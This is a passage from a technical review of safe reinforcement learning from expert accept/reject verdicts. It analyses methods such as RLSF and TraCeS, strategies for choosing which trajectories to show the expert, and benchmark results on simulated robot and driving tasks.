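RLSF avoids the unstable product by changing the loss for rejected segments. It replaces 1 − ∏p, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with ∏(1 − p), the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per step. Training then amounts to labeling each step with its segment's label and fitting an ordinary classifier to single steps.

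Many of these labels are wrong, but only for safe steps. The expert rejects any segment that contains an unsafe step, so unsafe steps are always labeled correctly, but safe steps in the same segment are labeled unsafe too. Sabato and Tishby quote a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai that gives this idea some support. According to the theorem, if the items in a group are statistically independent, learning from group labels is as easy as learning from single items with one-sided random errors. However, the steps of a drive are far from independent, because each state follows from the last.

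The RLSF loss also ignores whether another step already explains a rejection. Suppose the expert rejects a two-step segment, and the current estimates of the probability that each step is safe are 0.99 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The second step already explains the verdict, so the loss under the product rule is only 0.10. The RLSF loss is 4.71, of which 4.61 comes from the first step. Training will therefore lower the first step's estimate, even though the verdict is no reason to doubt that step. Chirra and colleagues prove that their loss is never smaller than the product-rule loss, so a low value would guarantee a good fit to the verdicts. But the value can't get very low if many safe steps occur in both accepted and rejected segments.

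We can work out what the classifier learns in the ideal case. Suppose a particular step (a state together with an action) occurs d_g times in accepted segments and d_b times in rejected ones. It contributes −d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

The estimate is the fraction of the step's occurrences that were in accepted segments. RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if this fraction is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

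Suppose a car waits safely at a junction in eight segments. The expert accepts three of them and rejects the other five because of something elsewhere in the segment. The estimate for waiting is 3/8, so RLSF marks it as unsafe. In the ideal case, RLSF can't mark a truly unsafe step as safe, because such a step never occurs in an accepted segment, so its d_g is zero and its cost is 1.

The estimated cost of any policy is therefore at least as high as its true cost, so a policy that meets the threshold under the estimate also meets it under the true cost. This guarantee requires error-free verdicts, at least one example of every possible step, and a classifier that reaches the optimum exactly.

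### When caution becomes a problem

A cost function that marks every step as unsafe would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how many safe steps RLSF marks as unsafe. RLSF makes this mistake when more than half of a safe step's occurrences are in rejected segments, which becomes more likely as segments get longer.

One of the test tasks allows a total cost of 40 over 1,000 steps, or 4% unsafe steps. If a policy used this whole allowance and its unsafe steps were scattered at random, the chance that the other 17 steps in a safe step's 18-step segment were all safe would be 0.96¹⁷, just under one half. RLSF would then mark every step as unsafe. Unsafe steps usually cluster, so somewhat longer segments might work. But an expert who rejects any run with at least one unsafe step would reject nearly every full run of this policy, even though the policy is feasible.

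Overestimates of a state's cost also tend to persist, while new verdicts can correct underestimates. If the estimated cost is too high, the policy avoids the state, so the expert never sees the trajectories that would show it is safe. Chirra and colleagues offer this as one reason policies became overly cautious when the agent kept only about two rounds of past feedback.

They also tried to offset the bias by raising the cost threshold by a constant. In the one task where they tested this, larger constants gave better results. But the policy is guaranteed to be safe only if the constant is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

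### How well RLSF works

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks, with six training runs per task. In the Circle tasks, a robot must move around a circle without crossing two boundary lines. The pendulum and swimmer tasks also restrict position, while HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are walking or running robots with a speed limit. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot must reach a target, or push a block to it, without touching obstacles.

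All the verdicts came from a script that used the true cost. The table compares the average RLSF run with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained method that had access to the true cost. In the first seven tasks, the cost threshold is zero, and the percentages are the share of steps that broke the constraint. The last four tasks have a limit on total cost.

| Task | Expert judges | Number of verdicts | Known cost, best run: return and violations | RLSF, average: return and violations | RLSF return as a share |
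|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | whole run | 890 | 45.3, 0.4% | 36.4, 1.9% | 80% |
| Car Circle | whole run | 1,063 | 14.3, 0.8% | 9.4, 0.5% | 65% |
| Biased Pendulum | whole run | 3,939 | 717, 0% | 721, 0% | 101% |
| Blocked Swimmer | whole run | 647 | 22.6, 3.9% | 16.1, 0.01% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | whole run | 4,113 | 2,787, 0.4% | 2,113, 0.06% | 76% |
| Hopper | whole run | 1,925 | 1,705, 0.2% | 1,409, 0.3% | 83% |
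| Walker2d | whole run | 4,170 | 2,947, 0.2% | 2,783, 0.05% | 94% |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | single steps | 7.9 million | 26.2, cost 34.2 | 24.7, cost 35.1 | 94% |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | single steps | 3.9 million | 27.4, cost 41.7 | 24.3, cost 41.3 | 89% |
| Point Push (limit 35) | single steps | 6.4 million | 6.0, cost 26.1 | 2.7, cost 30.5 | 45% |
| Car Push (limit 35) | single steps | 3.4 million | 3.1, cost 20.5 | 1.5, cost 27.7 | 50% |

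RLSF reportedly reached about 80% of the performance of the best run trained with the known cost in 7 of the 11 tasks. Six reached 80%, and HalfCheetah fell slightly below it. The comparison is demanding because it sets RLSF's average against the best of several runs. RLSF also did better than two methods that learn by imitating accepted trajectories and avoiding rejected ones, even though those methods received a verdict on every trajectory.

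A patient person could give 890 verdicts on whole runs, but not 7.9 million on single steps. Chirra and colleagues used single steps in the Goal and Push tasks because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, which makes the unsafe steps hard to pick out in a long segment. When they tried longer segments in Point Goal, the overestimation was much larger than in Point Circle and performance dropped considerably. The Goal and Push results therefore show that the agent can learn from an automatic judge of single steps, but not that it can trace a verdict on a longer segment to its steps. Five of the seven tasks with whole-run verdicts met the 80% mark, if we count HalfCheetah.

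The driving tests also used single steps. An untrained driving policy was so unsafe that the expert would have rejected every long segment, and Sabato and Tishby show that learning is impossible in that case. The scenarios were a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. RLSF broke the constraint about as often as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and far less often than an agent trained only on reward.

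The transfer to the Doggo robot, mentioned in the first section, used a cost learned from verdicts on single steps for the Goal task and one learned from verdicts on whole trajectories for the Circle task. In the Circle task, Doggo earned a return of 2.00 and broke the constraint on 0.18% of steps when trained with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. We would expect a cost that errs on the side of caution to lead to less reward and fewer violations, but with three runs each, some of the difference could be chance.

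### Tracking whether a trajectory is still acceptable

Low and colleagues designed TraCeS for settings where the expert tolerates a few brief departures from the lane, objecting only when they add up, and the agent knows neither the cost nor the threshold. They assume only that a trajectory can't become acceptable again once it has become unacceptable. This holds for crashes and for any limit on a total of non-negative costs, but not for an expert who forgives a rough start if the rest of the ride is smooth.

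Let Pₜ be the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable after step t. TraCeS writes it as a product of factors, one for each step so far:

Pₜ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₜ, where qₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ and P₀ = 1

The factor qₜ is the fraction of the remaining probability that is left after step t. The cost of the step is −ln qₜ, which is zero if the step leaves the probability unchanged and large if the step reduces it sharply.

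| Step | Still acceptable, Pₜ | Factor qₜ | Cost −ln qₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The costs add up to 1.71, which is −ln 0.18, so the total cost of a trajectory depends only on its final probability.

The formula has the same form as the RLSF product rule, but while each RLSF factor depends only on the current state and action, each TraCeS factor also depends on what has happened so far. A car's first departure from the lane may barely lower the probability that the trajectory is acceptable, while an identical departure may lower it sharply if it uses up the expert's tolerance. Once the trajectory is almost certainly unacceptable, further departures have little effect. The policy therefore needs some memory, as the previous section explained, and TraCeS gives it a short numerical summary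 of the trajectory so far.

A recurrent neural network reads the trajectory one step at a time and updates this summary. A second network compares the summaries before and after each step and outputs a probability distribution for the step's cost. The distribution covers only positive costs, so every factor stays between 0 and 1 and Pₜ can never rise. Low and colleagues train both networks by directly maximizing the likelihood of the verdicts, without a substitute loss like the one in RLSF.

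TraCeS deals with long products in three ways. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, caps the cost of a single step at 7, and, in the main experiments, also learns from verdicts on the opening parts of trajectories. Multiplying by 0.99 at each step gives 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.82 after 20, so verdicts on short openings still provide a useful training signal. They also narrow down when the violation happened. If the expert accepts the first 20 steps but rejects the first 40, something between steps 21 and 40 caused the change.

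The learned costs don't necessarily match the hidden true costs. Suppose the expert tolerates 25 unsafe steps, and a trajectory has 26. All 26 contributed equally, but the sharpest drop in Pₜ comes at the last one. Low and colleagues compared the learned costs with the true ones and found that TraCeS concentrates cost near the point where the total crosses the limit and assigns relatively little to steps whose true cost is zero. These costs are enough to guide a policy, but they only partly show which steps caused the verdict.

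### From an acceptance rate to a cost limit

Because the agent doesn't know the threshold on the true cost, Low and colleagues work with the target rate d, the fraction of trajectories that must be acceptable. If P(ξ) is the estimated probability that trajectory ξ is acceptable, the requirement becomes

E[P(ξ)] ≥ d

Standard constrained methods need a limit on the average of a sum, but P(ξ) is a product. Jensen's inequality provides the link. It implies that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

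ln E[P(ξ)] ≥ E[ln P(ξ)] = −E[total step cost]

If the average total cost is at most −ln d, the right-hand side is at least ln d, so E[P(ξ)] is at least d. The limit on the learned cost is therefore −ln d, or about 0.105 when d is 0.9.

Suppose half of a policy's trajectories have a probability of 1 and the other half 0.81. Their costs are 0 and 0.21, which average 0.105, so the policy exactly meets the limit. Its average probability is 0.905, slightly above the required 0.9.

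The gap is much larger when some trajectories are almost certainly unacceptable. If nine trajectories in ten have a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the tenth has 0.01, the average probability is 0.901, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. The policy exceeds the limit if more than about 2.3% of its trajectories are this bad and the rest have a probability of 1. A target of 90% can work like a target of nearly 98% if the network assigns rejected trajectories probabilities this close to zero.

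Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is at most Var(P)/(2ε²), where ε is the lowest probability that any trajectory can have. In the half-and-half example, this bound is 0.0069, close to the actual gap of 0.0055. But for trajectories of 1,000 steps, the cap of 7 per step allows ε to be as small as e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful. Low and colleagues expect the gap to shrink in practice as the estimates become more stable. That seems plausible if the policy reaches the point where nearly all its trajectories are acceptable, but the gap would still be large for a policy with a 10% rejection rate, even with a perfect network.

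The inequality is conservative, but the overall method doesn't guarantee safety. The estimate P(ξ) has to be accurate for the trajectories that the current policy produces, so the agent keeps asking for verdicts as the policy changes. For continuing tasks, Low and colleagues also discount later costs. This makes the total smaller, so a policy can keep the discounted total within the limit and still miss the target d.

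### Tests with a hidden cost and threshold

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, with eight training runs each. Every unsafe step had a true cost of 1, and a script labelled a trajectory as acceptable as long as its total cost stayed within 25. TraCeS had access to neither number. Its main competitors were:

- PPO-Lagrangian, which had the true cost and the threshold.
- RLSF, which had the threshold but not the cost.
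- A simple baseline, which had neither. It learns a cost for each step and a threshold, and applies the logistic link to the difference.

Each entry in the table gives the average reward and then the average true cost. The last column gives the number of trajectories the script labelled during policy training. The RLSF software doesn't support the four Run tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | Simple baseline | TraCeS | Labelled trajectories: RLSF / baseline / TraCeS |
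|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6 | 40.2, 25.3 | 43.2, 16.2 | 3,244 / 12,000 / 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7, 29.1 | 39.9, 2.6 | 40.2, 22.7 | 41.1, 19.8 | 3,422 / 12,000 / 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 18.0, 28.2 | 17.4, 11.3 | 7,479 / 12,000 / 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2, 28.3 | 13.7, 20.2 | 15.3, 44.0 | 15.2, 11.9 | 7,601 / 12,000 / 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 3,097, 20.3 | 2,885, 19.5 | 9,036 / 6,000 / 4,657 |
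| HalfCheetah | 3,008, 2.1 | 2,469, 0.5 | 2,624, 99.7 | 2,373, 22.4 | 4,349 / 6,000 / 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,620, 284.2 | 1,611, 17.1 | 6,690 / 6,000 / 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,491, 16.7 | 2,211, 24.1 | 15,227 / 6,000 / 5,735 |
| AntRun | 684, 25.4 | – | 655, 33.3 | 591, 21.4 | – / 6,000 / 6,521 |
| BallRun | 580, 17.8 | – | 486, 35.3 | 457, 24.7 | – / 6,000 / 2,627 |
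| CarRun | 578, 22.0 | – | 569, 13.3 | 568, 23.3 | – / 6,000 / 8,832 |
| DroneRun | 459, 33.2 | – | 446, 18.1 | 440, 13.6 | – / 6,000 / 3,494 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks. The simple baseline exceeded the limit in seven, sometimes by a wide margin. Low and colleagues suspect that this is partly because many combinations of cost and threshold fit the verdicts equally well. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in five tasks even though it used the true cost, since its penalty weight tends to make the policy's cost swing above and below the limit. CPPO-PID, which also uses the true cost, is a better comparison because it exceeded the limit in only one task. TraCeS earned at least 86% as much reward as CPPO-PID in 11 tasks and 79% as much in HalfCheetah.

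TraCeS had a larger advantage over the simple baseline when each run had only 1,000 labelled trajectories. It kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in every task, while the baseline exceeded that limit in ten tasks. Having fewer labels reduced the reward, for example from 2,211 to 1,657 in Walker2d. When the researchers raised the hidden limit to 50, TraCeS stayed just below it in two of the four tasks tested and further below it in the other two, so it had learned from the verdicts that more cost was acceptable.

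The comparison with RLSF is less clear. TraCeS earned more reward in six of the eight shared tasks and used fewer labelled trajectories in six. RLSF usually had a far lower cost, averaging below 6 in five tasks. In three tasks, Low and colleagues also gave TraCeS slightly fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF had used, and RLSF earned at least as much reward in all three, at a much lower cost. However, RLSF was given the threshold, and the script's verdicts didn't match its assumption that an acceptable trajectory contains no unsafe steps, because the script accepted trajectories with up to 25.

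The results also don't directly test the requirement that TraCeS trains for, which is that 90% of trajectories be acceptable. The table shows average costs, and we can't tell from an average of 24.1 in Walker2d how many trajectories stayed within the limit of 25. The average also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so some runs probably ended above the limit.

### How much the extra labels help

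The label counts understate the expert's work, because each labelled trajectory in the main tests had a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 steps in the Run tasks. At one verdict every 20 steps, a 1,000-step trajectory had 50 verdicts. A person could mark just the first unacceptable checkpoint instead of giving all 50 separately, because violations are irreversible. That mark would still give the agent much more information than a single yes or no for the whole trajectory.

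The counts also exclude the labelled data that Low and colleagues used to train the network before policy learning began. This pretraining gave the network an initial accuracy of 89% to 97%. When they skipped it in four tasks, the average cost stayed below 25, and the reward was 2% to 18% lower than in the main tests.

The hardest version of the problem has one verdict at the end of each trajectory and nothing else. Low and colleagues tried it on four tasks, with 5,000 labelled trajectories per run:

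| Task | Main tests: reward, cost | Final verdict only: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,885, 19.5 | 2,519, 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373, 22.4 | 1,530, 50.8 |
| AntRun | 591, 21.4 | 518, 26.6 |
| CarRun | 568, 23.3 | 511, 6.2 |

The reward fell in every task, and the average cost exceeded the limit in two, including HalfCheetah, where it was twice the limit and varied greatly between runs. TraCeS can therefore learn something from final verdicts alone, but not reliably.

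A few intermediate verdicts may be enough for some tasks. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, asking for a verdict every 100 steps instead of every 20 did no harm in Ant, where the reward rose. In Walker2d, however, the reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380 and the average cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0. Low and colleagues think this may be because the best Walker2d policies operate close to the limit, so small errors in the learned cost matter more.

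### Costs for the steps that lead up to a violation

Sometimes the expert shows exactly when the violation happened, for example by stopping the run, but the agent still has to learn what led up to it. A car that is already too close to the one in front may not be able to brake in time, so penalizing only the final step gives the agent little guidance.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't ask further questions. The method trains a network to predict from the opening part of a run whether the expert will stop it. The cost of each step is how much that step changes the prediction. A final correction makes the costs add up to 1 for a stopped run and 0 for any other.

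We can apply this to the four-step trajectory above, assuming the expert stopped it at the last step. The predicted probability of a stop after each step is 0.02, 0.05, 0.81 and 0.82. The changes are therefore 0.02, 0.03, 0.76 and 0.01, and the correction adds 0.18 to the last step. Step 3 again receives most of the cost. Unlike in TraCeS, a step can have a negative cost, for instance when the car brakes in time and the predicted probability falls.

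Because the costs always add up to the expert's label, every policy has the same average total cost as before, and the best feasible policy doesn't change. Gelo and colleagues prove that this holds however bad the network's predictions are, so the proof doesn't show that the costs fall on the right steps. The agent benefits in practice because it gets a training signal throughout the run, not only at its end.

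They tested the method on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded runs for each and a script that stopped a run at the first unsafe step. The method led to fewer violations than leaving the whole cost on the final step. It also did better than a classifier that, somewhat like RLSF, learns which steps occur in unsafe runs. On the highway, the classifier assigned high costs only very close to other vehicles, while the new method's costs rose gradually as the car approached them. Gelo and colleagues report about five times fewer violations without a statistically significant loss of reward. With so few training runs, however, a moderate loss could easily go undetected.

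They acknowledge that their method finds statistical associations, not causes. If most of the stopped runs in a data set were in heavy traffic, entering heavy traffic will raise the prediction and receive a cost, even if the actual mistake was following too closely. RLSF has the same weakness, as the car waiting at the junction showed. The agent can distinguish heavy traffic from following too closely only if it has also seen runs in which the car drove through heavy traffic at a safe distance and the expert did not object.

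## Which trajectories should the expert be shown?

Whether an agent can tell heavy traffic from following too closely depends on which trajectories the expert judges. The agent records far more trajectories during training than anyone could watch, so it has to choose which ones to show. ACOL can plan its questions exactly because its cost is a weighted sum of known features. When the cost is a neural network, finding the most valuable set of trajectories takes too much computation, as Chirra and colleagues note, so practical methods use simpler rules.

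### Why random choice wastes answers

Suppose the agent knows that the minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist is between 1.1 m and 1.8 m, and 95% of its recorded overtakes leave more than 1.8 m. Every candidate rule accepts those overtakes, so if the expert never errs, the agent can infer the answers without asking, as *Activized Learning* (2011) points out. About 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen overtakes would then give it no new information. An untrained policy can cause the opposite problem, where the expert rejects almost everything. If the expert sometimes errs, a few obvious cases are useful as catch trials, but far fewer than 950 are needed.

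The trajectories that are useful to show the expert also change as the policy improves and enters new states. Among newly collected trajectories, Chirra and colleagues found that their cost network was less accurate on novel ones than on familiar ones.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using people's comparisons of short clips. In a simple navigation task, standard selection methods often picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips worked better. In walking and running tasks, taking even 20% of the clips from the agent's whole history made learning less efficient.

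RLSF and TraCeS avoid most of this problem by picking from trajectories that the latest policy produced. But the learned constraint may be inaccurate elsewhere, which matters if someone wants to reuse it for another task. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes the choice of where to be accurate explicit for reward labels. It measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty over a chosen distribution of states, so labeling can concentrate on the states a good policy is expected to visit.

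Random sampling is still the best way to check a policy. If the agent shows mostly borderline trajectories, the expert might reject 40% of them even if the policy's true rejection rate is only 5%. Haroon and Fleming therefore label a uniformly random sample when they calibrate their method, which makes their statistical test exact. If the expert accepts 95 out of 100 randomly chosen trajectories, the estimated acceptance rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

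### Entropy and disagreement

One rule is to show the expert the trajectories whose verdicts are hardest to predict, as measured by entropy, the function H(p) from the search for a single threshold. Entropy is 1 bit when the estimated probability of a yes is 50%, and 0.08 bits when it is 99%.

Entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more answers reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the answers, for example when the expert is undecided, and more answers don't reduce it. The cyclist expert with the logistic link approves a 1.5 m gap half the time. An agent that always picks the trajectory with the highest entropy will keep asking about 1.5 m gaps long after it has learned that approval rate.

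Ensemble disagreement tries to isolate the epistemic part. The agent trains several networks on the same verdicts, starting from different random weights, and looks for trajectories on which their predictions differ. One way to score the disagreement is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) derives this kind of score as the expected information from an answer about the model's parameters. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses it with a set of sampled models and explains that the second term discourages questions whose uncertainty comes mostly from human labelling noise. The table shows how the score would work with four networks.

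| Overtake | Predicted P(yes) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m gap, many past answers | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First overtake in fog | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 m gap, many past answers | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the first two overtakes equally, while disagreement picks the one in fog.

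QUIVR, a system from *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026), keeps the rules that fit all the yes-or-no labels so far and asks the user about the trajectory on which those rules disagree most. It then discards the rules that the answer contradicts, and stops when the remaining rules agree on every unlabelled trajectory. This is efficient with a reliable user, but one mistaken answer can eliminate the correct rule.

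Disagreement can also favour trajectories that are unusual but irrelevant. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) added white-noise inputs to a training set, and the disagreement rule picked more of them than the paper's own method did. For a car, this would be like asking the expert about runs with a broken camera. Networks trained on the same verdicts may also share a mistake, in which case they agree and the agent never asks the expert about it.

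In practice, choosing trajectories by disagreement doesn't fully avoid cases that people can't judge. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a teacher who skips a pair of clips when their total rewards are too close. In four tasks, only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by disagreement were clear enough to answer, compared with 36% to 50% for a simpler baseline. The disagreement method still outperformed that baseline in all nine tasks they tested.

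Mu and colleagues' method first favours pairs that are likely to be clear, then picks those with the most disagreement. In a small test with people, it raised the share of answerable pairs from 53% to 63% and the accuracy of the answers from 67% to 87%. Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear worked much worse, probably because those pairs were too similar to one another. For yes-or-no verdicts, this suggests avoiding the trajectories closest to the boundary without choosing only obvious ones.

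Two papers disagree on whether it helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used an image-recognition test in which both kinds could be calculated exactly. Choosing images by epistemic uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy, and needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. But *probly* (2026), which compared practical estimates of uncertainty, found that total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. The best rule in that comparison was margin sampling, which picks cases where the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. When the only answers are yes and no, margin sampling gives the same ranking as entropy.

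The likely reason is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary, where answers also reveal the most about the cost weights, at least until the agent has asked about the same gap many times. Choosing trajectories by entropy is therefore reasonable early on, but it wastes queries if the agent keeps returning to the same doubtful cases.

### Novelty and relative spread

RLSF ignores the predicted verdict and asks about trajectories that contain new states. Its procedure has three steps:

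1. The agent multiplies each state's list of numbers by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. This gives a short binary code, which similar states tend to share.
2. A state counts as new if its code is absent from all the trajectories the expert has judged.
3. The agent shows the expert every trajectory with at least e new states, where e is a number chosen in advance.

Novelty approximates epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. The expert also gets fewer questions as training goes on, because fewer trajectories are new. Showing a trajectory updates the counts, so a near copy in the same batch usually no longer qualifies as novel.

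However, a state can be new without being relevant to safety, such as an empty road in a new town. The code can also miss differences that matter, because it depends on the direction of the list of numbers and not on its size. If gap and speed were the only two numbers, a 1 m gap at 5 m/s and a 2 m gap at 10 m/s would get the same code. The rule also works poorly with a noisy expert, because a state stops counting as new after a single verdict, even a mistaken one.

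TraCeS uses the network's own distribution for the cost of each step. Low and colleagues score a trajectory by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the total predicted cost divided by its mean:

CV(ξ) = √(Σₜ Var[cₜ]) / Σₜ E[cₜ]

The agent asks about the highest-scoring trajectories above a cut-off. Low and colleagues call the score a lightweight proxy for uncertainty, not an ensemble-style estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The training loss gives no reason to expect the spread in total cost to match how much the agent doesn't know. The expected loss for an accepted trajectory depends only on the mean total cost, while for a rejected one, a wider spread around the same mean increases the loss.

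The formula can also give a higher score to a trajectory whose verdict is easier to predict. A trajectory with a mean cost of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 1, although the network gives it about a 98% chance of being acceptable. One with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35 scores only 0.5, although its verdict is much less certain.

The score also depends on how the cost is distributed over the steps. If each of 1,000 steps has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.001, the independent errors largely cancel and the score is 0.03. If a single step has the whole cost, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the score is 1. The rule therefore tends to select trajectories whose cost is concentrated in one or two steps. That may be useful when violations are sudden, but less so when many small departures from the lane add up.

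The extra computation seems a weak objection to an ensemble here, though it is the usual one. The TraCeS network is so small that running and retraining it added only about 4% to training time in two tasks. Five such networks might add 20%, which matters less than the expert's time. Neither Chirra and colleagues nor Low and colleagues compared their rule with an ensemble.

### How the rules performed

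Chirra and colleagues compared choosing trajectories by novelty, at random, and by average entropy per step. Novelty used about 1,950 queries. The other two methods had a budget of 2,000, either spread evenly over training or concentrated at the start. Novelty did better than every combination of the other methods and schedules. Among those, entropy did better than random choice, and concentrating the queries at the start did better than spreading them evenly.

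These results are encouraging, but each averages only three training runs, all with error-free verdicts. The novelty rule also determines when the expert is queried, so some of its advantage may come from better timing. The entropy rule was at a disadvantage because averaging over steps can hide a single uncertain step in a long trajectory. RLSF's tendency to mark safe steps as unsafe may also contribute to the difference, since a selection rule that finds more rejected segments can worsen that tendency.

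Low and colleagues compared spread-based selection with random selection on 12 tasks. Each run used 1,000 labelled trajectories and a hidden cost limit of 25. Each entry gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

| Task | Random selection | Spread-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 40.1, 17.0 | 41.4, 23.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 40.8, 17.0 | 39.5, 22.1 |
| CarCircle1 | 15.3, 15.3 | 15.8, 13.3 |
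| CarCircle2 | 14.3, 14.8 | 15.1, 22.6 |
| Ant | 2,498, 20.1 | 2,522, 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,152, 22.4 | 2,086, 21.3 |
| Hopper | 1,293, 31.1 | 1,426, 18.0 |
| Walker2d | 1,361, 18.9 | 1,657, 22.6 |
| AntRun | 459, 24.6 | 494, 23.0 |
| BallRun | 402, 30.8 | 414, 24.3 |
| CarRun | 559, 20.0 | 566, 21.4 |
| DroneRun | 411, 10.2 | 423, 7.8 |

Random selection exceeded the limit in Hopper and BallRun, while spread-based selection stayed below it in every task. Low and colleagues think these two tasks are harder because early trajectories can contain large, concentrated violations, the pattern the spread formula favours. The BallRun difference is almost three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. In Hopper, costs under random selection varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

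In the other ten tasks, both methods met the limit. Spread-based selection earned more reward in eight, usually by a small amount, and random selection had the lower cost in five. Spread-based selection therefore seems to protect against occasional failures more than it improves the typical result. Random selection was a strong baseline because it drew from the latest policy's trajectories and each trajectory received many verdicts.

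*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests possible improvements. Its method, DUO, selects pairs of trajectories for people to compare based on how informative the pairs are, how much they differ from one another, and how close they are to the current policy. TraCeS does not check for variety, so it could fill a batch with near copies of one high-scoring trajectory.

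The agent could also design new trajectories to ask about instead of choosing from those it has recorded. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose start and goal positions so that an expert's shortest safe path is likely to run along an uncertain part of the boundary. In a simulated quadcopter task, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of test points correctly, compared with 94.2% with randomly chosen positions. In a simpler vehicle simulation, most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles. Their expert demonstrates paths rather than judging them, so an agent that needs yes-or-no verdicts would have to produce the uncertain trajectories itself, preferably in a simulator.

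### How much to judge at once

The agent also has to decide how finely to divide each trajectory, which trades precision against the number of answers.

Under RLSF's rule for verdicts, the answers are least predictable when the expert accepts about half of the segments. With 4% of steps unsafe, as in the earlier example, this happens when segments are about 17 steps long. If the policy improves until only 0.4% of steps are unsafe, it happens at about 173 steps. This suggests starting with short segments and lengthening them during training, whereas RLSF keeps the length fixed. However, RLSF would need somewhat shorter segments than these to limit its overestimation of costs.

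Low and colleagues tested TraCeS with different intervals between checkpoints, the points at which the expert judges the trajectory so far. They kept the number of labelled trajectories at 1,000. Each entry again gives reward and cost.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522, 16.3 | 2,767, 14.3 | 2,803, 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086, 21.3 | 2,131, 28.3 | 1,991, 22.6 |
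| Hopper | 1,426, 18.0 | 1,505, 24.5 | 1,502, 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657, 22.6 | 1,398, 29.6 | 1,380, 28.0 |

With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the cost stayed below the limit of 25 in all four tasks. At each of the longer intervals, it exceeded the limit in two tasks. In Hopper, the reward hardly changed, but the standard deviation of the cost between runs rose from 4.7 to 20.2, so a single training run became much less dependable. Only Ant did better with fewer checkpoints.

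The comparison favours frequent checkpoints because it uses the same number of trajectories at every interval, so shorter intervals give the learner more answers. A full 1,000-step trajectory has 50 checkpoints at the shortest interval and 10 at the longest. The expert could therefore judge five times as many trajectories at the longest interval with the same number of answers. Low and colleagues did not test whether the extra trajectories would make up for the lost precision.

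The agent could also choose the checkpoints one at a time. Because a violation is irreversible, it can ask about the first 500 steps, then about the first 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Finding which of the 50 intervals contains the violation, or that there is none, takes at most six answers per trajectory, only two more than with ten intervals. This assumes the expert makes no mistakes, since one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong part of the run.

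## Can the agent stay safe while it is still learning?

The selection rules in the previous section favour doubtful trajectories, and the agent usually has to run a trajectory before the expert can judge it. In a simulator, a crash only takes up the time needed to run and judge it. On a real road, the agent has to attempt a doubtful overtake to ask about it. Agents trained with RLSF or TraCeS break the constraint during training, so both methods suit learning in a simulator.

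### The cost of asking only about safe options

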